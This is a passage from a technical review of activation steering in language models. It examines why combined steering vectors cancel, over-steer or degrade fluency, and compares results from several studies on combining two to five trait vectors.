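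The kind of behaviour matters within a study, as the two unresponsive cases in the system–user experiment show. But it doesn't explain why the prompt dominated in the Big Five study. Bas and Novak found personality traits among the easiest behaviours to steer, and Blas and colleagues successfully steered the same five traits in models of up to 32 billion parameters. A more likely cause is a poor choice of direction. Frising and Balcells chose their directions by how well they predicted trait scores, but a direction that predicts well can still steer poorly. In the system–user experiment, the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance only to 0.156.

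Model size could also matter. McKenzie and colleagues tested five models, and only Llama 3.3 70B, which Frising and Balcells used, recovered in more than 1% of responses. But the models also differed in training and design, and even Llama 3.3 70B rarely recovered.

The effect of training frequency is still a conjecture. Testing it would require counting how often each target occurs in a model's training data, then comparing how far equally strong vectors shift the log-odds. Comparing only whether the prompt or the vector prevails would mix the vector's effect with the model's default.

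Another plausible explanation, which these studies did not test, is the choice of which tokens to steer. Frising and Balcells added their vector at one token, while Rahman and colleagues added theirs at every token, including those of the contrary request. Steering every token may change how the model represents the request itself, so the vector could weaken the prompt's effect as well as oppose it. But the two studies also differed in their models, vectors and tasks, so a fair test would keep these and the prompt fixed and change only which tokens are steered.

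When a vector is added only at the end of the prompt, the prompt can also counteract it throughout the answer, because every later token can attend to the prompt again. This would help explain why the character descriptions dominated, but Frising and Balcells didn't measure attention. Zeng measured how much each instruction contributed, through attention, to the first word of the answer, but only without steering.

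McKenzie and colleagues provide indirect evidence that earlier text helps a model resist steering. They took 447 responses in which the model had recovered and scored how relevant the steered text was after different beginnings. Relevance averaged 8.7 with no earlier answer text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The on-topic passage was as long as the corrected text, so length doesn't explain the difference between the last two scores. The experiment doesn't show whether attention to the user's question contributed. Blocking later tokens from attending to the question, while leaving the steering and the rest of the text unchanged, would test that directly.

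## Why do steering vectors interfere with one another?

A prompt and a steering vector act on the model in different places, but two steering vectors at the same layer are added to the same activations. Part of their interference therefore depends on their directions and lengths. The rest depends on what else the vectors contain and how later layers process them.

### Cancellation and over-steering

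Suppose v₁ and v₂ are steering vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c, and an operator adds both with the same coefficient α. The push along v₁ is the dot product of v₁ with the sum:

v₁·(αv₁ + αv₂) = α(1 + c)

because v₁·v₁ is 1 and v₁·v₂ is c. The push along v₂ is the same, and the length of the sum is α√(2 + 2c). The table includes the two cosines that *ORBIT* reports for layer 14 of Llama 3.2 3B.

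| Pair | Cosine | Push along each vector | Length of the sum | Length needed for a push of α along each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, nearly opposite | −0.9 | 0.10α | 0.45α | 4.47α |
| "Concise" and "expert" | −0.45 | 0.55α | 1.05α | 1.91α |
| At right angles | 0 | 1.00α | 1.41α | 1.41α |
| "Casual" and "empathetic" | 0.46 | 1.46α | 1.71α | 1.17α |

Both cosines are too far from zero to be due to chance. Each activation in Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 entries, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

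When the "concise" and "expert" vectors are combined, each trait gets little more than half its intended push. Multiplying both coefficients by 1.8 restores the full push, but the sum is then 1.91α long, compared with 1.41α for two vectors at right angles. Correcting for cancellation therefore brings the combined vector closer to the strengths at which text breaks down.

"Casual" and "empathetic" have the opposite problem. If the operator tuned each coefficient separately, using both vectors pushes each trait about 46% too far. Lowering both coefficients to 0.68α gives each trait its intended push, and the summed vector is shorter than it would be if the two vectors were at right angles.

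The cosine between two steering vectors also depends on the layer. *ORBIT* found pairs that were nearly at right angles at one layer and strongly opposed at another. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that vectors for different languages had cosines of about 0.6 to 1.0 in early layers and lower cosines in later ones. Vectors for different kinds of attribute, such as language and conciseness, stayed nearly at right angles. A layer that suits one pair may therefore be a poor choice for another.

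### Unequal lengths and larger numbers of vectors

Difference-in-means vectors also vary in length. In Llama 3.2 3B, *ORBIT* found that the longest trait vector was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7, but only about 1.5 times as long at layers 14 and 21. Which trait had the longest vector depended on the layer.

If one vector has length L and the other length 1, and α is 1 for both, the push along the shorter one is 1 + Lc. Suppose L is 2.8 and c is −0.45. Both are measured values, though they come from different traits and layers. The push is then 1 − 1.26 = −0.26, so the model moves away from the shorter vector's trait even though the operator added that vector. The push along the longer vector is still 2.35.

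Scaling all vectors to the same length prevents this, but doesn't make their effects equal, because the same push can change one trait much more than another. The operator still has to choose the coefficients together. For several unit vectors, the push along vector i is

αᵢ + the sum of αⱼcᵢⱼ over all the other vectors j

Ten vectors have 45 pairwise cosines, and changing one vector's coefficient can change how far the activations move along all ten directions. Adding more vectors also makes it more likely that at least two strongly oppose each other.

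Another option is to average the vectors, as Subbiah and colleagues do in one of their methods. This keeps the total small but weakens every trait. If n unit vectors are at right angles, each contributes 1/n of its original push to the average. With four vectors, each trait gets a quarter of its push, and the average is half as long as a single vector. Dividing the sum by √n instead keeps the total length at 1 and gives each of the four traits half its push. Any larger equal push for all four would make the total longer.

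### Why fluency falls as vectors accumulate

Vectors at right angles don't cancel, but they still weaken one another through normalisation, the rescaling before each part of a layer. Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 all use a method called RMSNorm for this, as *Angular Steering* (2025) notes. It divides the activation x by

RMS(x) = (length of x) / √D

where D is the number of entries. The result always has length √D. The model then multiplies each entry by a learned weight, so the output lies on a fixed ellipsoid whatever the length of the input, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves.

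In an invented example, an activation of length 10 holds the model's information about the text. An operator adds steering vectors of length 5, all at right angles to it and to one another. By Pythagoras' theorem, adding one vector increases the total length to √(100 + 25) ≈ 11.2. Rescaling the total to length 10 shrinks the original content to about 8.9, or 89% of its former size.

| Vectors added | Total length before rescaling | Original content after rescaling | Each steering vector after rescaling |
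|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | – |
| 1 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 12.2 | 8.2 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 17.3 | 5.8 | 2.9 |

With four vectors, the original content keeps 71% of its size, and each steering vector is about a fifth weaker than it would be alone. To restore all four to the strength of 4.5 that each has alone, the operator would have to double α, which would cut the original content to 45% of its size. With five vectors, no value of α would restore them all to 4.5.

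The loss is worse when the vectors overlap. If each pair of the four vectors had a cosine of 0.46, only 54% of the original content would remain. Vectors that cancel one another preserve more of it, but only because they steer less in combination.

Small differences between texts shrink too. *Chaos in reason* (2026) derives that when a state grows longer, the next normalisation shrinks any small change to it by the same factor. A word that would normally shift the activation by 1 therefore shifts it by at most 0.71 after four of these vectors are added.

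There is some direct evidence that normalisation limits steering. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that a vector trained for layer 24 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked less well than one trained for layer 25. Adding it just after layer 25's first normalisation made it work as well as the layer 25 vector. This evidence comes from only one location in one model.

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested the role of length in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from the activations. The classifiers did almost as well when every activation was scaled to length 1, but performed close to chance when given only the length. The direction of an activation therefore holds nearly all the information about these concepts. Shrinking an activation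 back to its original length after adding a fixed vector also made little difference, as expected if the next normalisation discards the length.

Another of their tests fits less well. They rotated every token's activation to a chosen cosine with the concept direction, then varied only its length. At a cosine of 0.7, which leaves the other content at 71% of its size, increasing the activation to 1.2 times its original length lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and hardly changed the concept score.

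Aparin and Gaintseva, who steered only one concept at a time, suggest that a strongly steered activation of fixed length has too little room for other information. But activations that differ only in length are the same after normalisation, so the next block receives the same input. The difference must arise when the block adds its output to the running sum, which is longer in one case than in the other. The example with vectors of length 5 leaves this out, so it shows why damage accumulates but can't be used to predict how much fluency a model loses.

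### What a vector contains besides its trait

A cosine measures how similar two vectors are, but doesn't explain the similarity. If the cheerful examples used to build a vector are also longer than the others, the vector also pushes towards long answers. More generally, any factor that correlates with the trait in the examples can contaminate the vector, as *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) includes this in its theory by treating a difference between two activations as a weighted sum of several overlapping concepts.

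*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) measured how much such content matters in a speech model, using recordings of ten speakers. It compared emotion vectors built from half of the speakers with vectors built from the other half. The two anger vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.65, only slightly above the 0.60 between anger and surprise. The two happiness vectors had a similarity of 0.60, against 0.59 between happiness and surprise. Only sadness was clearly distinct, with a margin of 0.58 between its similarity to itself and to the nearest other emotion. Steering followed the same pattern and missed its target for the emotions with small margins. Different emotions looked more alike when their vectors came from the same speakers, and about a third of the apparent similarity was due to the speakers' voices.

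When steering vectors are added together, the part they share grows faster than the parts specific to each trait. In a hypothetical example, each vector has a part of length 1 for its own trait, at right angles to the other trait parts, and a part of length 0.5 that all the vectors share. The shared part makes up 20% of one vector's squared length. In a sum of four vectors, each trait part still has length 1, but the shared part has length 2 and makes up half of the squared length. This happens even though the cosine between any two of the vectors is only 0.2. Xu and Sun's ethical vectors are an extreme example, since they consisted almost entirely of a shared part.

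Steering vectors with a low cosine similarity can also have similar effects. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) used seven kinds of prompt to build vectors for the same behaviours. Vectors for the same behaviour had pairwise cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86, yet worked about equally well.

In Bigelow and colleagues' theory, two steering vectors can interfere even when they are at right angles. Adding a vector v at strength α changes a trait's log-odds by α(w·v), where the weights w describe how the activation affects that trait. Whether a second vector interferes with the first trait therefore depends on its dot product with w, not with the first vector. For example, if w is (1, −0.5) and the two vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), adding the second at strength 1 lowers the first trait's log-odds by 0.5.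 Steering with one vector and scoring the other trait is therefore a better test of interference than the cosine between the vectors.

### How later layers change the effects

After steering, the activation passes through the remaining layers, where the vectors' effects may no longer add together as they did at first. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traced how vectors for one behaviour, refusing a request, act in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. About a tenth of the connections between the models' components were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect.

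They then blocked different routes. Freezing the attention scores, which determine how much weight each token gets, reduced the steering effect by only 8.83% on average. Freezing the information that attention passes on reduced it by 64%, and removing the vector from the input to the multi-layer perceptrons reduced it by about 45%. These reductions overlap, so they sum to more than 100%.

This result gives a partial reason to expect additivity. If the attention scores stay fixed, an attention head only multiplies the normalised activations by constants and adds the results. Apart from the effect of normalisation, two vectors applied together then change the head's output by the sum of their separate effects. Most departures from additivity should therefore come from normalisation and the multi-layer perceptrons. But Cheng and colleagues studied only refusal and never combined vectors for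 different traits. A vector that controls which of two instructions a model follows might rely much more on changes in attention.

The study gives another reason not to rely on cosines. Three refusal vectors made by different methods had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 but acted through nearly the same connections. Vectors for two different traits could likewise act through the same components, even if they are almost at right angles. In one model, Cheng and colleagues also found an attention head that worked against the steering, so even a single vector can have effects that partly oppose one another.

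When two steering vectors are applied together, a multi-layer perceptron can produce effects that neither vector has alone. For example, a unit might output zero until its input exceeds 1, and then output the excess. If each vector raises the input from 0 to 0.6, neither changes the unit's output by itself. Together they raise the input to 1.2, and the unit outputs 0.2. This could cause a side effect that testing each vector separately would not reveal.

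Zhou (2026) argues in *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* that such side effects accumulate. Models represent more features than their activations have dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles, and steering one feature slightly activates or suppresses many others. In a purely linear system, these positive and negative effects would tend to cancel, but a unit that replaces negative values with zero keeps only the positive ones. If the effects follow a normal distribution around 0 with standard deviation σ, their average after this step is about 0.4σ.

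In Zhou's experiments on features from images of simple shapes, correlated features such as colour and shape broke down sooner than random ones. The theory describes a possible mechanism, but the evidence for it is limited. The theory relies on a simplified model that cuts off negative values sharply, whereas Llama, Qwen and Gemma use smoother activation functions.

### Inputs on which a vector fails

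Some failures that look like interference also occur when a vector is used alone. Braun and colleagues tested steering on 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality, using Llama 2 7B Chat. They built each vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500 others. On average, steering made the wanted answer more likely, but it made that answer less likely for about a third of the test questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets.

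A low success rate for combined steering vectors doesn't prove that they interfere with one another. Suppose two vectors each work on two-thirds of inputs and don't affect each other. If their failures are independent, both work on 44% of inputs, and three such vectors all work on 30%. If the two vectors always fail on the same inputs, both work on 67%, and if they never fail on the same input, both work on 33%. To identify interference, researchers need to check whether each vector worked by itself on the same input.

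The one-third figure is probably too high for many studies that combine several vectors, since researchers usually choose traits that are easy to steer. It also comes from multiple-choice questions and one fairly old model.

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training data that predict how reliable a vector will be. The first is how closely the differences between individual pairs of examples agree in direction with the final vector, which is their average. If half of the differences are (1, 3) and the other half are (1, −3), the final vector is (1, 0), which resembles neither. Most of each difference has cancelled out before the operator adds a second vector. The second property is how well examples with the behaviour separate from those without it along the line through the two groups' averages. The groups formed distinct clusters when steering worked well and overlapped when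 it worked badly.

In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) concludes that adding one fixed vector is often too simple, because many behaviours don't correspond to a single straight direction. For such behaviours, a second vector may move the activation to a region where the first has a different effect. The cosine between the two vectors can't capture this, because it is the same for every input.

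### Overlapping vectors, linked traits and contradictions

If adding a second vector weakens the first trait, the vectors may overlap, the model may have learned that the two traits rarely occur together, or the traits may contradict each other. These causes need different remedies, but the scores can look the same for all three.

The vectors for "concise" and "expert" overlap and partly oppose each other, even though an answer can be both concise and expert. *ORBIT*, which rotates activations towards several traits at once, raised both scores slightly.

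Other traits are linked in the world or in the training data. If experts in the training data usually write at length, a model steered towards expertise may write longer answers even if the vector doesn't itself push towards length. The cultural values that Dang and colleagues studied may be linked this way, since they are correlated across real countries.

Contradictory traits can't both appear fully in the same text. For example, an answer can't be a single short sentence and also explain every step in detail. When two vectors steer toward such traits, one trait's score should drop even if both vectors work.

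To test whether two traits contradict each other, researchers can look for text, by a person or a model, that scores high on both. If they find some, they can rebuild the vectors from balanced examples. For "concise" and "expert", this means equal numbers of short expert, long expert, short lay and long lay answers. If the cosine falls to near 0 and the interference disappears, the original examples caused the interference. If the interference remains although the cosine is near 0, later layers probably link the traits.

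Changing coordinates mainly helps with overlap. The simplest version, which Subbiah and colleagues also tested, removes the second vector's component along the first. If the vectors are (1, 0) and (−0.45, 0.89), the second becomes (0, 0.89). It no longer reduces the push along the first, and it loses only about 11% of its length. The correction works only one way, because the first vector still pushes against the second's original direction.

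When an operator sets each trait to a target value and the steering vectors overlap, setting the second trait can overwrite part of the first. The result then depends on the order of the changes, whereas order makes no difference when the operator adds vectors at one layer. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) removes this dependence by giving every steering vector its own coordinate, so that changing one coordinate leaves the others as they were. Any combination of values is possible as long as no vector is a weighted sum of the others.

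These guarantees apply to the activation at the steered layer. They carry over to the text only if later layers treat the coordinates as separate traits. A change of coordinates can therefore stop an operator from pushing on length by accident, but if the model has learned that experts write at length, steering it towards expertise can still make its answers longer. The change also doesn't prevent the losses from normalisation, which occur even between vectors at right angles. If the traits contradict each other, the operator still has to decide how much of each to accept.

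## How much control and fluency is lost as vectors are added?

Combining two steering vectors sometimes causes almost no loss and sometimes makes the expression of both traits collapse. In the most detailed test with four vectors, most ways of combining them left no trait expression. The outcome depends heavily on the traits and on the strength of each vector.

### Five behaviours in one model

Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) ran an early test in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, steering Llama 2 7B Chat with vectors for five behaviours: myopia (preferring a smaller reward now), wealth seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration, and political sycophancy. Each test question had two fixed answers, and the score was the share of answers that matched the behaviour.

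They first tuned each vector separately, trying 14 strengths at eight layers. They rejected any setting where more than 5% of the answers were invalid or the model gave the same answer more than 95% of the time. Four of the five vectors then moved the score in both directions, but the sycophancy vector had almost no effect.

Next they merged all five vectors into one at layer 15. They tested eight versions, summing or averaging the vectors, using the tuned coefficients or setting every coefficient to 1, and adding or subtracting the result. Only myopia moved substantially in the intended direction. No version kept a substantial effect on wealth seeking, and opposition to immigration generally moved the wrong way. Some versions made the model give nearly the same answer to every question.

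Part of this failure comes from the coefficients. Averaging five vectors gives each only a fifth of its strength. Summing them with tuned coefficients avoids that problem, but when the vectors were subtracted, the sycophancy vector had a coefficient of 5, while the others had 0.5 to 2. It barely changed sycophancy, but it made up more than half of the total coefficient and could still disturb the other four.

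The researchers also kept the vectors separate and added them at layers 11 to 15, all with the same coefficient. Myopia and wealth seeking now changed about as much as when each one's vector was used alone. The effects on agreeableness and opposition to immigration were smaller and less stable. At a coefficient of 1 or −1, the model's accuracy at predicting the next token of ordinary text and code fell by only a couple of percentage points.

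Van der Weij and colleagues concluded from this that using separate layers was more promising than merging vectors. But they tried 81 values of the shared coefficient with separate layers and only eight merged vectors, so a plain sum at a better strength might have worked too. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* notes that such early failures don't settle whether adding vectors is generally unreliable or just understudied, and it combines languages with behaviours to look for conditions under which adding vectors works.

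### Two writing styles at once

Subbiah and colleagues tested a much wider range of traits in free text. They built 36 vectors for writing preferences, such as rhyme, emojis, formal tone and screenplay style, for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each vector they chose layer 16 or 20 and searched coefficients from 1 to 5, then refined the best one in steps of 0.1. They kept the strongest setting with a coherence score of at least 75, judged on answers to five questions.

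Even when used alone, the vectors varied widely in effectiveness. Bullet points, a formal tone and rhetorical questions were among the easiest traits to steer in both models, while rhyme, screenplay style and third-person narration were among the hardest. Emojis worked very well only on Qwen, and onomatopoeia only on Llama. The researchers suggest that steering suits traits that affect the whole answer, whereas rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines.

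They then combined two vectors in five settings:

- **Orthogonalised:** remove the second vector's component along the first, multiply both vectors by their tuned coefficients, and add them.
- **Different layers:** add each vector at its own tuned layer. If both have the same layer, move the second one layer down.
- **Tuned mean:** multiply the vectors by their tuned coefficients and average them.
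- **Unit norm, layer 16:** scale both vectors to length 1, average them, and multiply the result by a fixed α.
- **Unit norm, layer 20:** do the same at layer 20, with a different fixed α.

The trait scores below are out of 100. The loss is the average drop from the score each trait reached when only its own vector was applied.

| Model | Setting | Trait 1 | Trait 2 | Average loss | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
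| Qwen | Orthogonalised | 45.2 | 48.3 | 28.5 | 36.8 |
| Qwen | Different layers | 51.3 | 48.5 | 26.6 | 40.5 |
| Qwen | Tuned mean | 43.2 | 47.6 | 29.9 | 47.9 |
| Qwen | Unit norm, layer 16 | 39.4 | 33.5 | 40.1 | 97.0 |
| Qwen | Unit norm, layer 20 | 63.0 | 49.7 | 20.1 | 75.9 |
| Llama | Orthogonalised | 63.9 | 49.0 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Llama | Different layers | 55.2 | 50.7 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Llama | Tuned mean | 61.9 | 42.8 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
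| Llama | Unit norm, layer 16 | 51.0 | 41.4 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Llama | Unit norm, layer 20 | 55.8 | 42.6 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

The average score with one vector was about 76 on Qwen and 72 on Llama, so adding a second vector reduced trait expression by between a fifth and a half. Only the unit-norm settings kept average coherence above 75.

On Llama, the results show a trade-off between control and fluency, since orthogonalised vectors produced the strongest traits but often incoherent text. On Qwen, the unit-norm setting at layer 20 did better than all three tuned methods on both measures, so the tuned methods weren't trading fluency for control. They probably steered so hard that the damaged text also showed less of the traits.

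This is a likely result of tuning each vector separately. The search chose the strongest trait expression that still met the coherence limit, so many vectors may already have been close to that limit. Adding a second vector at full strength could then push the text past it, even if the two vectors didn't overlap.

The unit-norm settings were probably weaker. Subbiah and colleagues set α to about twice the average length of the steering vectors at that layer. When two vectors are averaged, each gets half of α, which is roughly equivalent to adding one vector of average length with a coefficient of 1. The separate searches tried coefficients from 1 to 5. The better coherence may therefore come more from weaker steering than from giving the vectors equal lengths. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to vary the overall strength of every method and compare trait expression at the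 same coherence.

The three tuned methods also overlap, because orthogonalising and averaging both require the vectors to be at the same layer, and the researchers used the different-layers method when the tuned layers differed. The methods' similar scores are therefore weak evidence about whether orthogonalising helps.

This fallback may also explain why the tuned mean damaged the text. The average of two vectors can't be longer than the longer of the two, so averaging should usually do no more damage than the stronger vector alone. But when the vectors are applied at different layers, both act at full strength. Some of the damage on Qwen may also have come from single vectors, since several made the text incoherent on their own.

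Two other studies suggest why using separate layers doesn't prevent the damage. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) steered one behaviour at a growing number of layers. When the strength at each layer stayed the same as layers were added, perplexity rose steeply from three layers onwards for the methods that steered strongly, mostly in one task. When the strength at each layer was reduced to keep the total roughly constant, perplexity stayed flat. The total amount of steering therefore seems to matter more than the number of layers.

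*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) adds that the vector for a later layer is computed from unsteered activations, so it may no longer point towards its trait once an earlier vector has changed the activations. Steering at several layers can still work, though. In the 2024 experiment, the vectors for myopia and wealth seeking kept their effects when added at separate layers.

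### Three and four styles

To test larger sets, Subbiah and colleagues used emails and summaries from PLUME, a benchmark for personalised writing. Each task comes with four preferences that are meant to go together. A news summary, for example, should have a step-by-step structure, similes, ampersands and the style of a children's book. GPT-4o scored how well the text met each preference on a scale from −2 to 2.

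As vectors were added, trait expression fell with every method, and coherence fell with every method except unit-norm, where it rose. With four vectors, trait expression averaged zero or less for most methods. The unit-norm setting at layer 20 gave the best balance between trait expression and coherence on Qwen, and the tuned mean did so on Llama.

Keeping α fixed explains why the unit-norm text became more coherent. If the vectors are at right angles, the push per trait and the total length change as follows, measured in average vector lengths:

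| Number of vectors | Push towards each trait | Total length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Some of the loss in trait expression therefore comes from dilution, which a higher α could reverse. Doubling α for four vectors would give each trait the same push as in a pair, and the total length would not exceed that of a single vector in this setting. Subbiah and colleagues also suggest raising α, but point out that the operator would then have to retune it for each number of vectors.

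They acknowledge that they couldn't tune everything, because choosing four coefficients together is a hard search problem. Their results show how simple recipes perform, and better tuning might recover part of the loss. The emails and summaries were also harder than the short questions used for tuning. Even with one vector, many traits scored much lower on them, especially in summaries. The four-vector scores include this loss, so they can't be compared directly with the two-vector table.

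### Personality traits that combined well

*PERSONA* reports far smaller losses, although it used the same Qwen model, layer 20, a similar recipe for the vectors and the same judge model, GPT-4.1-mini. The test that added the "inventive" and "nervous" vectors, each with α = 1, also scored the two target traits:

| Vectors | Inventive score | Nervous score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 |
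| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 |

Neither trait's score fell by as much as one point. In another test, the researchers kept the "outgoing" vector at α = 1 and raised the coefficient of "compassionate" from −1 to 2. The agreeableness score rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1. They found the same pattern at four neighbouring layers.

PERSONA also reports that the side effect on a correlated trait was only 18% of the main effect, but these results come from a single vector, so they show how precisely it works rather than how much control is lost when another is added. At α = 2, the "nervous" vector raised nervousness by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4. At α = 1, the increases were 32.6 and 7.7, so the side effect was 24% of the main one.

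The two-vector tests were also fairly easy. The "nervous" vector was well below its full effect at α = 1, since doubling α raised the score to 96.8. The model already scored high on compassion (90.8) before steering. The tests measured the traits but not coherence, so they can't show whether the second vector made the text worse.

PERSONA can also combine up to five vectors in a conversation. Before each reply, the model predicts a coefficient from −2 to 2 for each of the Big Five traits. The system ignores small coefficients and adds the remaining vectors. Over 800 turns of dialogue, a judge preferred the steered replies to unsteered ones in 73% to 91% of comparisons, depending on the model. This suggests that adding several vectors can be useful, but the comparison didn't measure how much control over each trait was lost. Accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell by at most one percentage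 point, but the predicted coefficients on that test were close to zero, so we can infer little from this about the harm stronger steering would do.

### Natural and steerable traits

Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of 19 traits in Qwen3-8B to see which kinds of traits combine well. They added both traits' vectors at layer 20 with α = 2.5, the highest strength they used. They call a trait natural if the unsteered model scores at least 70 for it and steering adds at most 10 points, and steerable if the unsteered model scores below 70 and steering adds at least 10. The scores are averages over several layers.

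By the categories introduced earlier, 64 pairs were constructive, 67 dominant and 40 destructive. In a dominant pair, one trait stays strong while the other drops, and in a destructive pair both drop by more than 20 points. The results depended strongly on the kind of trait:

| Pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Average sum of both scores (out of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 | 171.5 |
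| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 | 118.9 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 | 71.0 |

All the destructive pairs consisted of two steerable traits. Zeng and colleagues describe natural traits as anchors because when a natural trait is paired with a steerable one, the steerable trait may be suppressed, but the two don't both collapse.

Part of this follows from the definitions. A natural trait gains little from its own vector, so it loses little if a second vector cancels that gain. To lose more than 20 points, it usually has to fall below its score without steering. A steerable trait can lose that much if its vector stops working. The higher sums for natural traits are also unsurprising, since these traits start with high scores.

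The dominant and destructive categories overlap, but each pair received only one label, so some of the 22 mixed pairs labeled dominant could have large losses in both traits.

Destructive pairs of steerable traits included some that aren't obvious opposites, such as evil and sarcastic, angry and evil, and evil and sycophantic. A text can easily be both angry and evil, so over-steering is a more plausible explanation for that pair than contradiction. Destructive pairs also had the highest average cosine similarity, at 0.24, compared with 0.13 for constructive pairs and −0.02 for dominant ones. But these differences are small, and Zeng and colleagues warn that cosine similarity alone doesn't predict the outcome.

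They also had no random-vector control, so the damage may come merely from more steering and not from the second trait.

### Several vectors for the same trait

When combining vectors for the same trait, the operator wants them to overlap. The forum post *Experiments in Evaluating Steering Vectors* steered GPT-2-XL towards talking about weddings. The three best vectors worked on different prompts, and averaging them, by adding each at a third of the usual coefficient, worked better than using any one alone.

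Averaging helps because the vectors share the wanted direction but differ in their unwanted content. Suppose three vectors share the same wedding part, and each also has its own unrelated part, at right angles to the wedding part and to the other unrelated parts. If every part has length 1, the wedding part of the average still has length 1, but the unrelated part shrinks to 1/√3, or about 0.58. The wedding part's share of the squared length therefore rises from 50% to 75%.

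Averaging vectors for different traits preserves the part they share better than the parts specific to each trait, so the wedding result doesn't conflict with the losses that Subbiah and colleagues found.

The wedding evidence has other weaknesses. The judge, GPT-3, checked only whether the text mentioned weddings, not whether it was a sensible continuation. In the printed examples, all three continuations of a sentence about science turned to weddings. A commenter objected that text generated with the combined vector had little to do with the prompt, and the writer agreed that the test had not measured whether people would want such text.

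*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) shows that averaging vectors can fail even for one trait. It compared vectors from five pairs of instructions for the same concept. Some pointed in a different direction from the rest, which weakened the average and made the text incoherent before the concept was fully expressed. The paper proposes averaging only the largest group in which every two vectors have a cosine above 0.7, which has no effect when all five already meet that threshold.

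### Why the results differ

The studies disagree mainly because they tested different combinations of traits and strengths:

| Study | Traits | Strength | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subbiah and colleagues | Writing styles, many of them unusual | Tuned separately, or set by a fixed rule | Scored, with a minimum of 75 for tuning |
| *PERSONA* | Personality traits, some already strong | α = 1 in the main two-vector test | Not scored in the two-vector tests |
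| Zeng and colleagues | Personality, emotion and style | α = 2.5 for every vector | Not used to label pairs |

The kind of trait probably explains a good deal of this. A model writes helpfully and compassionately without steering, but it rarely writes in rhyme or as a screenplay. The "compassionate" vector in PERSONA therefore had little to change, while many of the style vectors had to produce a trait that was almost absent. In the classification by Zeng and colleagues, "compassionate" would count as "natural" at the layer PERSONA used, and unusual styles would mostly count as "steerable" if a vector could produce them at all.

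Strength matters just as much. At α = 1, the inventive and nervous vectors could both take effect. Zeng and colleagues used their highest coefficient for every pair, without regard to whether it degraded the text. α is also not directly comparable between models. Such comparisons would be fairer if researchers found the range in which each vector works and rescaled to it, as *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* does.

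The same α can have a stronger or weaker effect depending on the layer where the vector is added. In PERSONA's single-vector tests, the "careless" vector with α = 1 scored 15.6 at layer 15, 84.4 at layer 20 and 17.5 at layer 25. Two vectors that seem to combine well at one layer may do so only because one of them has little effect there. Zeng and colleagues used the layer that worked best for the most traits, but it can't have been the best for all of them.

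How a study treats coherence also affects which method appears to work. On Llama, Subbiah and colleagues got the highest trait expression, 56.5, from orthogonalised vectors. Among methods with an average coherence of at least 75, the best score was 49.2. Zeng and colleagues set no minimum coherence when they labelled pairs, so some of the pairs they labelled constructive may have produced both traits in incoherent text.

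Differences between judges are less likely to explain the large gaps. PERSONA and the two-vector test by Subbiah and colleagues used the same judge model. In PERSONA, three judge models gave similar scores, and the main judge's ratings correlated at 0.91 on average with those of human experts. But these checks used single vectors, and agreement may be lower when two vectors produce damaged text. Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b as the judge and checked it against GPT-4.1-mini on only three traits. A small bias in the judge could move pairs across the 20-point line, but it probably wouldn't create 40 destructive pairs.

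### From pairs to larger sets

The 19 traits form 171 pairs, 969 sets of three, and 3,876 sets of four. If the results for pairs could predict the results for larger sets, an operator would need far fewer tests.

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) gives some evidence that including interactions between pairs of directions helps predict a steered model's performance. It steered Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 combinations of 16 feature directions and measured the model's performance on 1,400 exam-style questions. One formula predicted performance by adding up a separate effect for each direction, and a second also included a term for each pair of directions.

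On combinations not used for fitting, adding pairwise terms raised rank fidelity, which measures how well the formula predicts the order of the results, from 0.59 to 0.78. The estimated residual, which measures what the formula fails to predict, fell from 0.64 to 0.39. Pairwise interactions therefore explained much of what simple addition missed, but left a considerable part of the response unexplained.

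The pairwise terms came from fitting the formula to many combinations, not from testing each pair alone. The experiment measured answers to exam questions, and the effects varied between subjects. It doesn't show an operator whether pairs can predict trait expression or fluency.

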